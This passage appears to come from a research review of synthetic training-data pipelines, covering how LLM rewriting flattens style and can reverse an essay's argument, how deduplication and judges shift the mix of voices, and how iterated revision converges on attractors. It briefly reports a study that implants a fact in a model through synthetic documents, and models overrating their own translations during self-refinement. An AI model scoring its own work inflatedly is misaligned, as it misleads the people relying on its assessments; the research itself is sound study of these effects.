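Dropping the word "improve" made little difference. Asking the models to preserve the voice cut the average shift by 32%, but 85% of the markers still moved in the same direction. The request limited what models add more than what they remove. It more than halved the increases in emotion words and word length, but it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of") by only 10% to 15%. It could also have the opposite effect. In one story, the narrator grows worried about a stranger and sends them a message. Claude, told to preserve the voice, added the line "Something inside me shifted."

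The narratives also became more alike. Claude reduced the variance of 45 out of 58 stylistic features, with a median reduction of 26%. Van Nuenen then tried to match each rewrite to its source by style alone. This succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. Vocabulary within each text became more varied, however, so a diversity measure applied to single documents would have shown an improvement.

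All three rewriters lowered the text's perplexity under GPT-2, a small older model. The effect was strongest for GPT-5.4 (d = 1.18) and weakest for Gemini (0.19), the reverse of their order in the table. So a rewriter that makes few visible changes can still make text much more predictable. If a judge with a familiarity bias then scores the documents, it may favor a polished letter over one the rewriter left alone.

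Van Nuenen chose the 13 markers from earlier research on style and did not test whether readers notice the changes. The experiment also did not include human editors, who would expand some contractions and break up run-on sentences too.

### Edits that change the argument

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model revisions of 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. Three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) revised the same drafts with the same comments, under instructions that ranged from fixing only the grammar to expanding the essay.

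The students' revisions were small and moved the essays' embeddings in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and mostly moved them in a common direction. The shifts were largest when the models expanded or completed an essay, as expected given how much those tasks leave open, but they were still clear when the models were told to make minimal edits. Minimal edits cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and raised adjectives by 40% to 87%. When the students revised their own work, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

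Some edits changed the argument. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It still concluded that America was not ready, which no longer followed, and added that this would remain true until the cars could be introduced efficiently. In a document meant to teach a model a value, such a reversal could do more damage than added polish.

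Some of this change may be a response to the expert's comments, which the models saw even when their instruction covered only grammar. Some of those comments concerned content. The comments do not explain everything, since emotional wording shifted more without them. All the essays also address the same question, which makes a shift in a common direction easier to produce. Abdulhai and colleagues illustrate the changed conclusions only with examples, so we cannot determine from them how common such reversals are.

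A separate experiment in the same paper is closer to writing from scratch. One hundred people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied on it heavily than among people without access. Participants with access chose how much to use it, so people with weaker opinions may have used it more.

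Two other studies from 2026 found milder effects. In one, *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, models polished claims with an explicit instruction to keep the meaning. Annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, although they disagreed about which claims had changed. A single claim gives a model less room to alter an argument than an essay does, and the instruction probably helped.

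*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared human text edited by models with text that models wrote from scratch. The generated text had high lexical diversity and high entropy (less repetitive patterns). Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly (d = 0.24) and lowered entropy (d = −0.28), so on these features it did not bring human writing closer to generated writing. This result is compatible with different models pulling text in a common direction when they edit, but it means that a model's editing habits can differ from its writing habits. A pipeline that checks rewritten documents only for the generator's usual traits may therefore miss the changes that editing makes.

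### Losing traces of a first language

A writer's first language often leaves traces in fluent English, such as how often they use "a" and "the". Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to recognise which of eight groups of writers, including American and British ones, an academic abstract came from. The group labels were inferred from names and affiliations. They then had models rewrite other abstracts with three different instructions, ranging from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency.

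One classifier's F1 score on abstracts from 2015 or earlier fell from 0.726 to 0.462 after GPT-4o rewrote them. The share of British abstracts it recognised fell from 56% to 11%. The same classifier scored 0.620 on unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, when many authors were already using AI tools.

Utami and Sasano see this as a shift toward American English, but their figures only partly support that. The precision and recall they report imply that the classifier labelled about 58 of the 400 abstracts American before rewriting and about 114 after. The number labelled Korean also rose, from about 47 to about 86. GPT-4o is unlikely to have made the English more Korean. More likely, rewriting removed the cues the classifier had learned, and the classifier defaulted to these two labels.

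The researchers call their result an upper bound on the effect in academic writing, because most authors do not run whole abstracts through a model. Many synthetic-data pipelines do run every document through one. However, a generator's imitation of a Japanese or Scottish writer may contain fewer of these subtle traces to begin with, so rewriting may remove less.

### Revising synthetic documents for realism

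Slocum and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how revision changes the appearance of synthetic documents. Their pipeline ends with a critique-and-revise step, intended partly to remove signs that a model had written the documents, such as unfilled placeholders for names. They then asked several models to rate how synthetic the documents looked.

The effect of revision on how realistic the documents seemed depended on which model judged them. Claude 4 Sonnet rated the documents as more synthetic after revision. Ratings from the original Llama 3.3 70B, the model the researchers planned to train, barely changed. Versions of Llama that had already trained on such documents rated the revised ones as slightly more realistic.

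The paper does not explain the difference. Revision may have removed the crude signs and added subtler ones, such as an even polish, that Claude was better at detecting. Claude models also wrote and revised many of the documents, so Claude 4 Sonnet may have been detecting patterns typical of Claude models. Either way, a realism filter that used Claude after this step would tend to reject documents because of changes meant to make them realistic.

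Revising the documents once still made models trained on them believe the implanted fact more strongly, but a second round added nothing. To see why revision helped, Slocum and colleagues started from poor documents that were vague, contained placeholders and sometimes contradicted the fact. They had Claude revise these with a different focus each time. Making the documents consistent with the fact or more direct in stating it strengthened belief substantially, while making them more realistic had much less effect. Revision therefore helped mostly by correcting the documents, which requires few of the rewriter's stylistic defaults.

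In another experiment, Claude was asked to replace technical language with lay language and change as little else as possible. The rewritten documents often looked more generic as well, which shows that a request to change one feature can alter others. Models trained on them believed the fact somewhat less on some tests, but the experiment can't show whether the lay language or the more generic style weakened the belief.

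### Base-Refine

Base-Refine is meant to improve documents through rewriting without making them alike. Zhu and colleagues have a base model write the drafts by continuing the pattern of three examples. Base models produce more varied text than instruct models but make more mistakes, so an instruct model then edits each draft separately. For school mathematics, it was told to correct errors, remove ambiguity and bring the style closer to the examples, without changing the theme of the problem.

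The researchers measured variety by the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of different items in a dataset, where a lower number means more variety. With 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models as drafters, the figures were:

| Data | Instruct drafts | Base drafts | Base drafts refined by Llama | Base drafts refined by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.421 | 0.313 | 0.305 | 0.302 |
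| Coding questions | 0.389 | 0.477 | 0.481 | 0.471 |
| Newsgroup messages | 0.246 | 0.162 | 0.134 | 0.285 |
| Emails | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.406 | 0.356 |

Refinement left similarity almost unchanged for mathematics and coding, and the paper draws its general conclusion from these two results. But when Llama refined the emails, similarity moved more than halfway from the base model's level to the instruct model's. After GPT-4o refined the newsgroup messages, they were more alike than Llama Instruct's own drafts.

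Refined data nevertheless trained better models. On all six tasks in the paper, the best result came from a refined dataset. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 1,000 problems and tested it on 500 others. They also ran an ablation, a version with one component replaced, in which an instruct model wrote the drafts as well as refining them. Before training, the small model answered 21.8% correctly. After training, the scores were:

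| Drafts | Unrefined | Refined by Llama | Refined by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the instruct model | 17.8% or 22.4% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| From the base model | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |

The paper gives two different scores for unrefined instruct drafts, and the lower one makes the method's advantage look larger. The scores for refined drafts don't have this problem. Starting from base drafts raised scores by 4.4 points with one refiner and 5.0 with the other. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o as the refiner raised them slightly more, by 5.4 to 6.0 points. With 500 test problems, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so neither gain from base drafts is convincing alone, though both refiners showed one.

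In the ablation, similarity was 0.42 both before and after refinement. Refinement did not remove the variety in the base drafts or add any to the instruct drafts, which supports the researchers' view that variety has to enter at the first stage. *PersonaFactory* is a partial exception. Its rewriting step did add variety of style, but only because each persona was an outside source of it.

A model's default style also persists when people edit its drafts to sound like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit model-written drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apologies until they sounded like their own writing. A style embedding showed that the edits moved the drafts toward each person's unaided writing. But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to their editors', and they were more alike than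 texts that people wrote alone. Participants nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented them as well as their unaided writing did. Adding unusual voices to default drafts in a late rewriting step may therefore work less well than it appears to.

### How both results can hold

In one project, revision made documents look more synthetic to Claude, while in the other it barely reduced the dataset's variety. These findings are compatible, partly because both projects measured the trained model's performance and found that one round of revision improved it. Both also gave the rewriter real errors to fix. The base model's mathematics drafts often contained wrong answers, and a corrected answer is better training data whatever its style.

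Claude's rating measures closeness to the default by judging how much each document resembles typical model output, while average similarity measures variety by comparing the documents with one another. In the formula at the start of this section, a rewriter can move the mean halfway to its default without changing the variance.

Embedding similarity also gives most of its weight to subject matter, and the instruction in Base-Refine protected the theme. Suppose that an embedding devotes 98% of its squared length to topic and 2% to style, in separate directions. The similarity of two documents is then

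0.98 × (similarity of topic) + 0.02 × (similarity of style).

If the documents start with unrelated styles and the rewriter gives them all the same style, the second term rises from 0 to 0.02. An average of 0.31 would rise only to 0.33 after a complete loss of stylistic variety, and even that increase would be hidden if the documents' topics became slightly less similar. The 2% figure is invented, and real embeddings do not separate style and topic so cleanly.

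Measurements on human text suggest that something like this happens. The average similarity between van Nuenen's original narratives and their rewrites was 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, although two of the three models had made the rewrites almost impossible to trace by style. In Sourati and colleagues' experiments, 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95, while the variance of writing complexity mostly fell. Both papers present the high scores as evidence that meaning survived. This is probably right for the subject and main events, but the scores are weaker evidence that a claim survived if it depends on a few words. For example, the essay in which "perks" and "cons" changed places would still be about whether America is ready for self-driving cars.

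In Base-Refine's data, average similarity among the newsgroup messages fell from 0.162 to 0.134 when Llama refined them. But the indistinguishability rate rose from 78% to 93%, where a perfect match with real data would score 75%. The refined messages had apparently become more varied in subject but also more typical than messages written by people, a change that the similarity measure did not capture.

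## What deduplication removes and what it keeps

Deduplication is also a filter, but it accepts or rejects a text for its resemblance to the rest of the pool, whatever the text's own merits. Suppose the pipeline groups near-copies together and keeps one text from each group at random. A text in a group of c(x) texts then survives with probability

a(x) = 1/c(x).

The texts a generator repeats most are usually its defaults, so deduplication should in principle move the data away from them and counteract a judge that scores familiar text higher. The actual effect depends on how the pipeline detects duplicates and which copy it keeps.

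### Three ways to find copies

Exact matching computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the characters) for each text and removes texts with the same hash. Changing one letter changes the hash, so this method catches only identical texts. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for producing synthetic training data, offers it alongside two looser methods.

One deduplication method compares short sequences of words or characters. The Jaccard similarity J of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. Computing J for every pair would take too long, so developers use a shortcut, MinHash. A hash function turns each sequence in a document into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J.

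Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, applied this to 96 snapshots of the web, using five-word sequences and 112 hash functions. They split the 112 numbers into 14 buckets of 8 and treated two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agreed in any bucket. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴,

which is 5% when J is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75 and over 99.9% when it is 0.9.

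Embeddings can also catch paraphrases, which share few word sequences. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, set out a procedure that NVIDIA's data toolkit follows:

1. Compute an embedding for every text.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters, each with a central point called a centroid.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within a cluster.
4. Treat pairs above a chosen threshold as duplicates, and keep one text from each group of duplicates.

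Clustering saves computation, but smaller projects often skip it. A greedy scan goes through the texts in order and keeps each one only if it is not too similar to any text already kept. *PersonaHate* (2026) ran such a scan on 305,616 descriptions of people with hateful opinions, based on posts from the forum 4chan. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, the scan removed 15.7% of them.

Other projects set the threshold as low as 0.70, as *DecomposeRL* (2026) did for factual claims. These thresholds are hard to interpret without knowing the embedding model. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly unrelated. Most models gave them similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 models' scores were between 0.6 and 1.

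### When a rare voice gains

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft letters are in dialect and the other 950 are in the generator's default style. The default letters form 190 groups of five near-copies, while the dialect letters repeat less and form 40 groups. Keeping one letter per group retains 20% of the default letters and 80% of the dialect letters, so dialect's share rises from 5% to 17.4%.

The same arithmetic can also reduce the share of dialect letters. If the generator writes dialect in only a few stock ways, the 50 letters might form just five groups, and their share would fall to 2.6%. Deduplication raises the share of whatever varies most, so it preserves a rare voice only if the generator can write that voice in many ways.

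Generators repeat themselves. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5 mini for five ideas in each of 200 separate requests. Among ideas from the last 50 requests, 34% of exam questions, 8.4% of creative writing prompts and 4% of packaging concepts were near-duplicates of ideas from the first 50.

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in much larger collections. As a collection grows, each document's nearest neighbour gets closer at a predictable rate, until near-duplicates start to accumulate faster than predicted. This acceleration began about ten times earlier in a synthetic collection of 44 million documents than in web text. The paper also found that the more capable a model is, the more similar the directions in which a document and its translation push its parameters.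 Paraphrases may therefore waste more of a strong model's training than of a weak one's.

But much default text is not a copy of anything. Lingo and Chhajer used the generator's estimates of how likely another model would be to produce each packaging idea. Of 1,000 ideas, 852 had an estimate of 10% or more, which counted as obvious. Deduplication at a threshold of 0.85 would have removed 26 of the obvious ideas and 4 of the other 148, leaving the share of obvious ideas unchanged at 85.2%.

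This is the most direct evidence on whether deduplication counters the default, and in this case it did not. However, the evidence comes from the least repetitive of the three subjects, and deduplication would have had far more to remove among the exam questions. The model's estimates are also a crude guide, because they were only very weakly related to how close an idea lay to the centre of the set.

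Deduplication can also increase the share of junk in a dataset. Penedo and colleagues at first deduplicated their web snapshots against one another, starting with the newest, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. They then trained one model on what remained of a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it, after deduplicating that text separately. The second model did better. The remaining text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, which had survived because nothing else resembled them. Deduplicating each snapshot on its own left five times as much text and produced better models.

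A synthetic-data pipeline could run into the same problem if it compares each new batch with everything it has accepted. As the ordinary ideas run out, a larger share of the accepted examples may be unusual only because they contain mistakes.

A strict threshold also leaves less training data. With exam questions, Lingo and Chhajer's full method left only 54 training examples at a threshold of 0.85, and a classifier trained on them had an F1 score of 12.7%. At 0.90 there were 164 examples, and the score rose to 44.9%. For packaging, the score fell from 30.5% to 14.2% at the looser threshold, but the number of categories also rose from 9 to 22, which made the task harder.

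### Which copy survives

Abbas and colleagues keep the copy least similar to the cluster's centroid, which is the least typical one. (*A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) wrongly reports that they keep the most similar one.) To test this choice, they trained three models on image-text data. Accuracy on a standard image benchmark was 66.90% with the least typical copies, 66.90% with random copies and 66.73% with the most typical ones, so the rule hardly matters for recognising images. The test is weak evidence about voices, because a model can recognise a dog equally well from many similar pictures.

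The choice could matter a great deal for dialect. Suppose the generator writes five versions of the same letter, each with a 30% chance of being in dialect, and the embedding model groups all five together. A random choice keeps a dialect version 30% of the time. Now suppose a judge picks the copy, and it always prefers the default voice. As in any best-of-n selection by such a judge, dialect survives only if all five versions are in dialect:

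| Copy that the pipeline keeps | Chance that it is in dialect |
|---|---|
| The judge's favourite | 0.3⁵ = 0.2% |
| A random copy | 30% |
| The least typical copy, if dialect is always less typical | 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% |

Selection by a judge is strongest in the largest groups, which are the ones deduplication was supposed to shrink.

Some recent pipelines choose which texts to keep by score. *Yuanbao-Reranker* (2026), which produces pairs of search queries and passages, keeps the pair in each group that a teacher model scores highest. Picking the top scores from the whole pool would favour short, easy sources, so a later stage sets quotas for different types of source. The quotas preserve the mix of types, but within each type the teacher's scores still determine which pairs are kept. A greedy scan keeps whichever copy comes first, so it would also keep the highest-scoring copy if an earlier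 stage had sorted the texts by score.

*VL-Dedup* (2026) kept only the top-scoring record from each group of image-caption pairs, deleting 187 records. Two AI auditors checked whether each deletion lost a fact that was missing from all the remaining captions. Both found a loss in 70 cases, and at least one did in 141. Keeping a random record from each group might have lost as much, so the result is better evidence against keeping only one record than against choosing it by score.

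*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) went further and moved the data away from typical text. It removed duplicates from web text with SemDeDup, clustered the remaining documents again, and discarded those closest to the centroids. A model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on the result reached the same perplexity in about 20% fewer steps than one trained on randomly chosen text, and its average accuracy on 16 tasks was 2% higher. The model gained on balance, although it got worse at predicting ordinary web pages, especially the ones that had been easiest to predict. One would expect that loss after removing typical documents. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on synthetic documents about values.

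Deduplication can be less drastic. The pipeline in *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) keeps several near-duplicates from each group instead of one, and *FineWeb2* (2025) records the size of each group so that developers can later restore some of the repetition.

### Opposed views that count as copies

Embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, so a text and its opposite can look like copies. Cao used nine embedding models to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Similarity to the original ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation. Deduplication at a threshold of 0.9 would treat the negation as a duplicate with all nine models but keep the paraphrase with six.

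That sentence is an unusually bad case. Across a larger set of pairs that people rated nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was nearer than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs people rated roughly similar, the negation was nearer about half the time.

Results are similar for arguments written in different words. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three embedding models on retrieving arguments for or against a claim. With the best of them, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but took the wrong side. If a claim had equally many arguments on both sides, ignoring the side would give about 50%.

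Fine-tuning lowered the error to 2%, but on another dataset it raised the share of results that took the right side on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. Adding a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and the argument together, brought the error back up to 35.3%, undoing most of the gain. The reranker was Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which also scores the pairs in *Yuanbao-Reranker*.

Embeddings do contain some information about stance. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found individual dimensions that separate negated sentences from affirmative ones almost perfectly, but these few dimensions have little influence on overall similarity. Cao improved the models' handling of negation by giving such dimensions more weight, and recommends doing this only for tasks where negation matters.

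Matching by word sequences has the same weakness when a small edit changes the value a text expresses. For example, a 300-word letter might praise an AI system for speaking frankly, and a second version might add "unless it would upset the customer" in the middle. The insertion removes 4 of the original's 296 five-word sequences and adds 10 new ones, so J is 292/306, or 95%. Penedo and colleagues' settings would almost certainly treat the two letters as duplicates, and choosing between them at random would keep the weakened version half the time.

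Ideas that differ without being opposed can also look like copies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models converge on the same few ideas even for open-ended requests, such as a metaphor about time. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined the responses and found one dominant metaphor along with many distinct, less common ones. Deduplication should help most in a pool like this, but between 20% and 32% of the pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. *Fine-T2I* (2026) uses that threshold for its model-written image prompts. The share could be higher or lower with a different embedding model.

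Deduplication by meaning can also remove voice, since a letter in dialect and its standard-English version mean the same thing. Removing either one may be a real loss. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that more varied topics helped one classifier and harmed another, but it credits varied style with preventing the classifiers from learning shortcuts.

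One remedy is to use similarity only to flag possible duplicates. In *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025), a language model checked whether pairs of programming tasks with similarity above 0.90 were really the same. In a pipeline for values, the model could instead check whether two texts take the same position in the same voice. This reintroduces a judge, but it judges something narrower than whether a text is good.

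Nobody seems to have measured how often deduplication removes minority viewpoints or changes the values in a text dataset. *OpenDebateEvidence* (2024), a collection of evidence from school and college debates, comes close. Deduplication at a threshold of 0.95 cut it from 2.63 million documents to 0.69 million, and the researchers note that most of the "duplicates" still had value, for example because different debaters had used the same evidence. They did not count how many of the removed documents argued for the other side. *FairDeDup* measured the effect of deduplication on social biases, but in models trained on images and captions. A test on text would need only a dataset with a known mix of positions on each topic, and a count of each position before and after deduplication.

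### Habits that cross topics

All these methods compare whole texts, so they miss a habit that takes up a small part of many different texts. SemDeDup finds web pages that share a template and differ only in a place name. But a letter about ferries and a memo about tax that both mention Sarah Chen will not look like duplicates.

Deduplication can even make such a habit more common. Suppose 200 of 1,000 documents end with a tidy reconciliation, and each of these is about a different topic. The other 800 have varied endings but form 400 pairs of near-copies. Keeping one document from each pair leaves 600 documents and raises the share with the tidy ending from 20% to 33%. Google DeepMind therefore searches separately for recurring patterns, in addition to removing prompts whose embeddings are too similar.

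## What repeated revision and repeated training do

A developer can repeat a pipeline's stages in two ways. One is to put the same document through several rounds of critique and revision, which changes the text but not the model. The other is to train a model on filtered synthetic data, have that model write the next dataset and start again, which changes the model too. In both cases, the effect of a small bias can grow large over ten rounds.

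### Where a long chain of revisions ends

The basic theory comes from research on how a language changes as each generation learns it from the last. In iterated learning, a learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish proved that, in a long enough chain, the learners' hypotheses no longer depend on the data the chain started with. How often each hypothesis appears comes to match the learners' prior, the probability they give it before seeing any data.

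Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, explain why. If h is a hypothesis and d the data, each learner draws a hypothesis from

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) · p(h),

and then draws new data from p(d | h). Alternating between these two draws is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard method that eventually produces pairs from the joint distribution p(d | h) · p(h). In that distribution, the hypotheses alone follow p(h), the prior.

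The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior and p(d | h), and that each sees only what the previous one produced. It also assumes that learners sample hypotheses in proportion to their probability instead of always choosing the most probable one.

Suppose a model revises letters and expects 5% of them to be in dialect. Dialect wording appears in 90% of the letters by dialect writers and, by accident, in 10% of the others. The chance that a dialect writer wrote a draft is then 32% if the draft has dialect wording (0.045/0.140) and 0.6% if it doesn't. If all the original letters are in dialect and the model picks the voice of each revision with these probabilities, the share in dialect falls to 29% after one revision, 11% after two and 6.5% after three, and eventually approaches 5%. If the wording identifies the voice 99% of the time, the share falls more slowly, to 83% after one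 revision and 18% after ten, but it still approaches 5%.

These results depend heavily on the assumption about sampling. If the model always picked the more likely voice, the first chain would lose all its dialect in one round, because the probability of dialect is only 32% even when the wording is dialect. The second chain would settle at 50% dialect, ten times the prior. A model that generates text at a low temperature mostly picks its most probable words, so it may not converge to its prior.

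The prior also depends on the instructions. If the prompt in every round says that the writer speaks in dialect, the 5% becomes much higher, and the chain converges to that higher figure instead. If every round also includes the original draft, the theorem no longer applies.

Zhu and Griffiths used the theorem to estimate GPT-4's priors, running 100 chains of 12 steps for each subject. In one experiment, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. These chains settled after about two steps, while chains about film earnings took about 11.

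A chain can end at an extreme. When GPT-4 repeatedly estimated how often a coin lands heads from ten flips, its estimates started at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and drifted toward 0 or 1, as people's estimates do in similar experiments. There is only modest evidence that the distributions these chains reach are the model's priors. For judgments about causes, the recovered prior predicted GPT-4's other answers with correlations of 0.86 and 0.79, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for a prior that treats all values as equally likely.

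### The telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) uses chains of whole texts, and its analysis does not assume that a language model has a prior. The researchers gave six models 20 human-written texts to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue. Each output became the next input, for 50 rounds, and every combination of model, text and instruction ran five times. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

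One starting text was an angry message from a Vietnam veteran. It quoted the recipient's sneers about the writer's service, including a question about rifle ammunition, and ended in a string of insults. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the message still ended the friendship and mentioned Vietnam and the missing apology. But the quotations were gone, and the insults had become a complaint about "a lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity". When the model was instead asked to take inspiration from the text, 50 rounds produced an appeal for authentic human connection, and 50 rounds of continuing the text produced a eulogy for a beloved friend.

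To describe such changes with numbers, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the values at the two ends of the chains:

end value = I + s × start value.

A value that a chain leaves unchanged satisfies x = I + s·x, so the fixed point is I/(1 − s). If s is between −1 and 1, running more chains of the same length, each starting where the last one ended, brings the value closer to this point. The paper calls the point an attractor and 1 − s its strength.

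In an invented example, positivity runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.3 and s is 0.4. The fixed point is 0.3/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. A hostile text that starts at −0.8 reaches −0.02 after 50 rounds and 0.29 after 100. The formula used here has the same form as the one for a single rewrite, with s in place of λ, but each step covers 50 rewrites. If every rewrite kept the same fraction of the distance to the fixed point, that fraction would be 98.2%, and the change in any one round would be too small to notice.

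Every combination of model, instruction and measure had a fixed point of this kind. Attraction was stronger by 0.22 to 0.42 when models continued a text than when they rephrased it. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero, while rephrasing left the original spread of positivity fairly intact. In a further test, the instructions given to Llama 3 8B ranged from making "very minor" changes to making "radical" ones. Attraction grew on every measure except length as the instructions allowed more freedom. Single rewrites show the same pattern.

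Strength measures how little the chains' final values depend on their starting values, not how alike the final texts are. If the final values were random and unrelated to the starting ones, s would be 0 and the strength would be 1, however widely the texts differed. The Llama models' texts split into two groups by positivity, and a single fixed point could lie between them, where there are few texts.

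A single round can also give the wrong ranking of models. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one round, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine. Base models had attractors too, so post-training is not the only source of the effect. Instruction training seemed to strengthen the pull toward attractors for toxicity and weaken it for reading difficulty.

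### Rounds of self-refinement

Revision pipelines often include a judge that decides whether to keep each new version. In self-refinement, the same model writes an answer, criticises it, revises it, and keeps the revision only if it scores the new version higher than the old one. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much models overrate their own work in this loop by averaging the model's score minus the true score.

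For translations from Yoruba into English, on a scale from −25 to 0, a graduate student supplied the true scores for samples from three models:

| Model | Overrating before refinement | Overrating after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The translations did not measurably improve according to the student's scores, although they became more fluent and easier to understand according to an automatic metric. In one example, the source sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4's first translation referred to "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave it −11. Two revisions later, the translation contained the same contradiction in slightly different words. The human rater still gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0, the score for a perfect translation.

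Some of this growth would occur even if the judge had no preference for its own work. The loop keeps a revision only when the score goes up, so it also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a judge's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and all 11 versions of a translation are equally good. The highest-scoring version would then be overrated by about 6 points, close to the increase for GPT-4. The 4-point figure is invented, and Xu and colleagues did not separate this effect from a real preference for the model's own style.

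The same effect appears when a model picks the best of several candidates. LLaMA-2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.75 points on average and the one it picked from 32 candidates by 20.9 points.

Refinement did help when the model could find the fault. When GPT-3.5 had to write a text using about 30 given concepts, it initially included them all in around 2% of cases, and by the fifth round in about 20%, though it still overestimated the improvement. Translation quality rose when the feedback came from a separate model that could see a correct translation, but a synthetic letter from a ferry mechanic has no correct version to compare with. The overrating levelled off after the fifth round for LLaMA-2 70B but kept growing for the smaller 7B and 13B versions. All these models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

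### Programs that keep returning to the same forms

More recent models show the same tendency with computer code. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models repeatedly change short programs that control an agent on a grid. The experiment accepted every valid change, so no judge could have caused the convergence. The researchers counted the distinct programs in each 300-step chain. They also counted the distinct structures, treating programs as the same if they differed only in details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

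Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced 150 chains of revisions, using 50 differently worded prompts. The typical chain contained only about ten distinct structures. In 87% of the chains, there were fewer than 20, which means over 93% of the changes in those chains led back to a structure already visited. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Gurkan and colleagues point out that earlier work found the same two-step cycles in repeated paraphrasing, so a chain of revisions need not settle on a single text.

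The wording of the prompt made an enormous difference. The table gives averages per chain, with 30 chains for each prompt, and compares them with a traditional method that replaces a random part of the program with random code:

| Source of the changes | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | about 270 | 143 |
| Prompt asking for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
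| Prompt asking for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Prompt asking for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Prompt asking for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Part of the gap may come from the model following instructions, since a model asked for small changes will not often alter a program's structure. Random replacement can change much more of a program in one step, so the baseline is not limited to equally small changes. Still, 300 small changes could have produced something new, and under most prompts they did not. Prompts with similar meanings also gave very different results, so it is hard to choose a good prompt without testing it.

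Variety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures, and it kept producing new ones even under the prompts that made Gemini converge. Each pairing of model and prompt in this comparison ran only once. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it, so convergence under repeated revision is common but not inevitable.

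### Retraining on selected output

When the model itself learns from each round, the selection compounds. The theorem of Ferbach and colleagues concerns a loop that repeats their pick of one sample in K, with each new model trained only on the picks. Let r(x) be the score, or reward, of output x. If K is large and each new model reproduces its training data exactly, the weights from successive rounds multiply, and after t rounds,

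p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(t · r(x)).

Running t rounds of selection and retraining has the same result as preference training with a penalty weight β of 1/t, so ten rounds are equivalent to preference training once with a β of 0.1.

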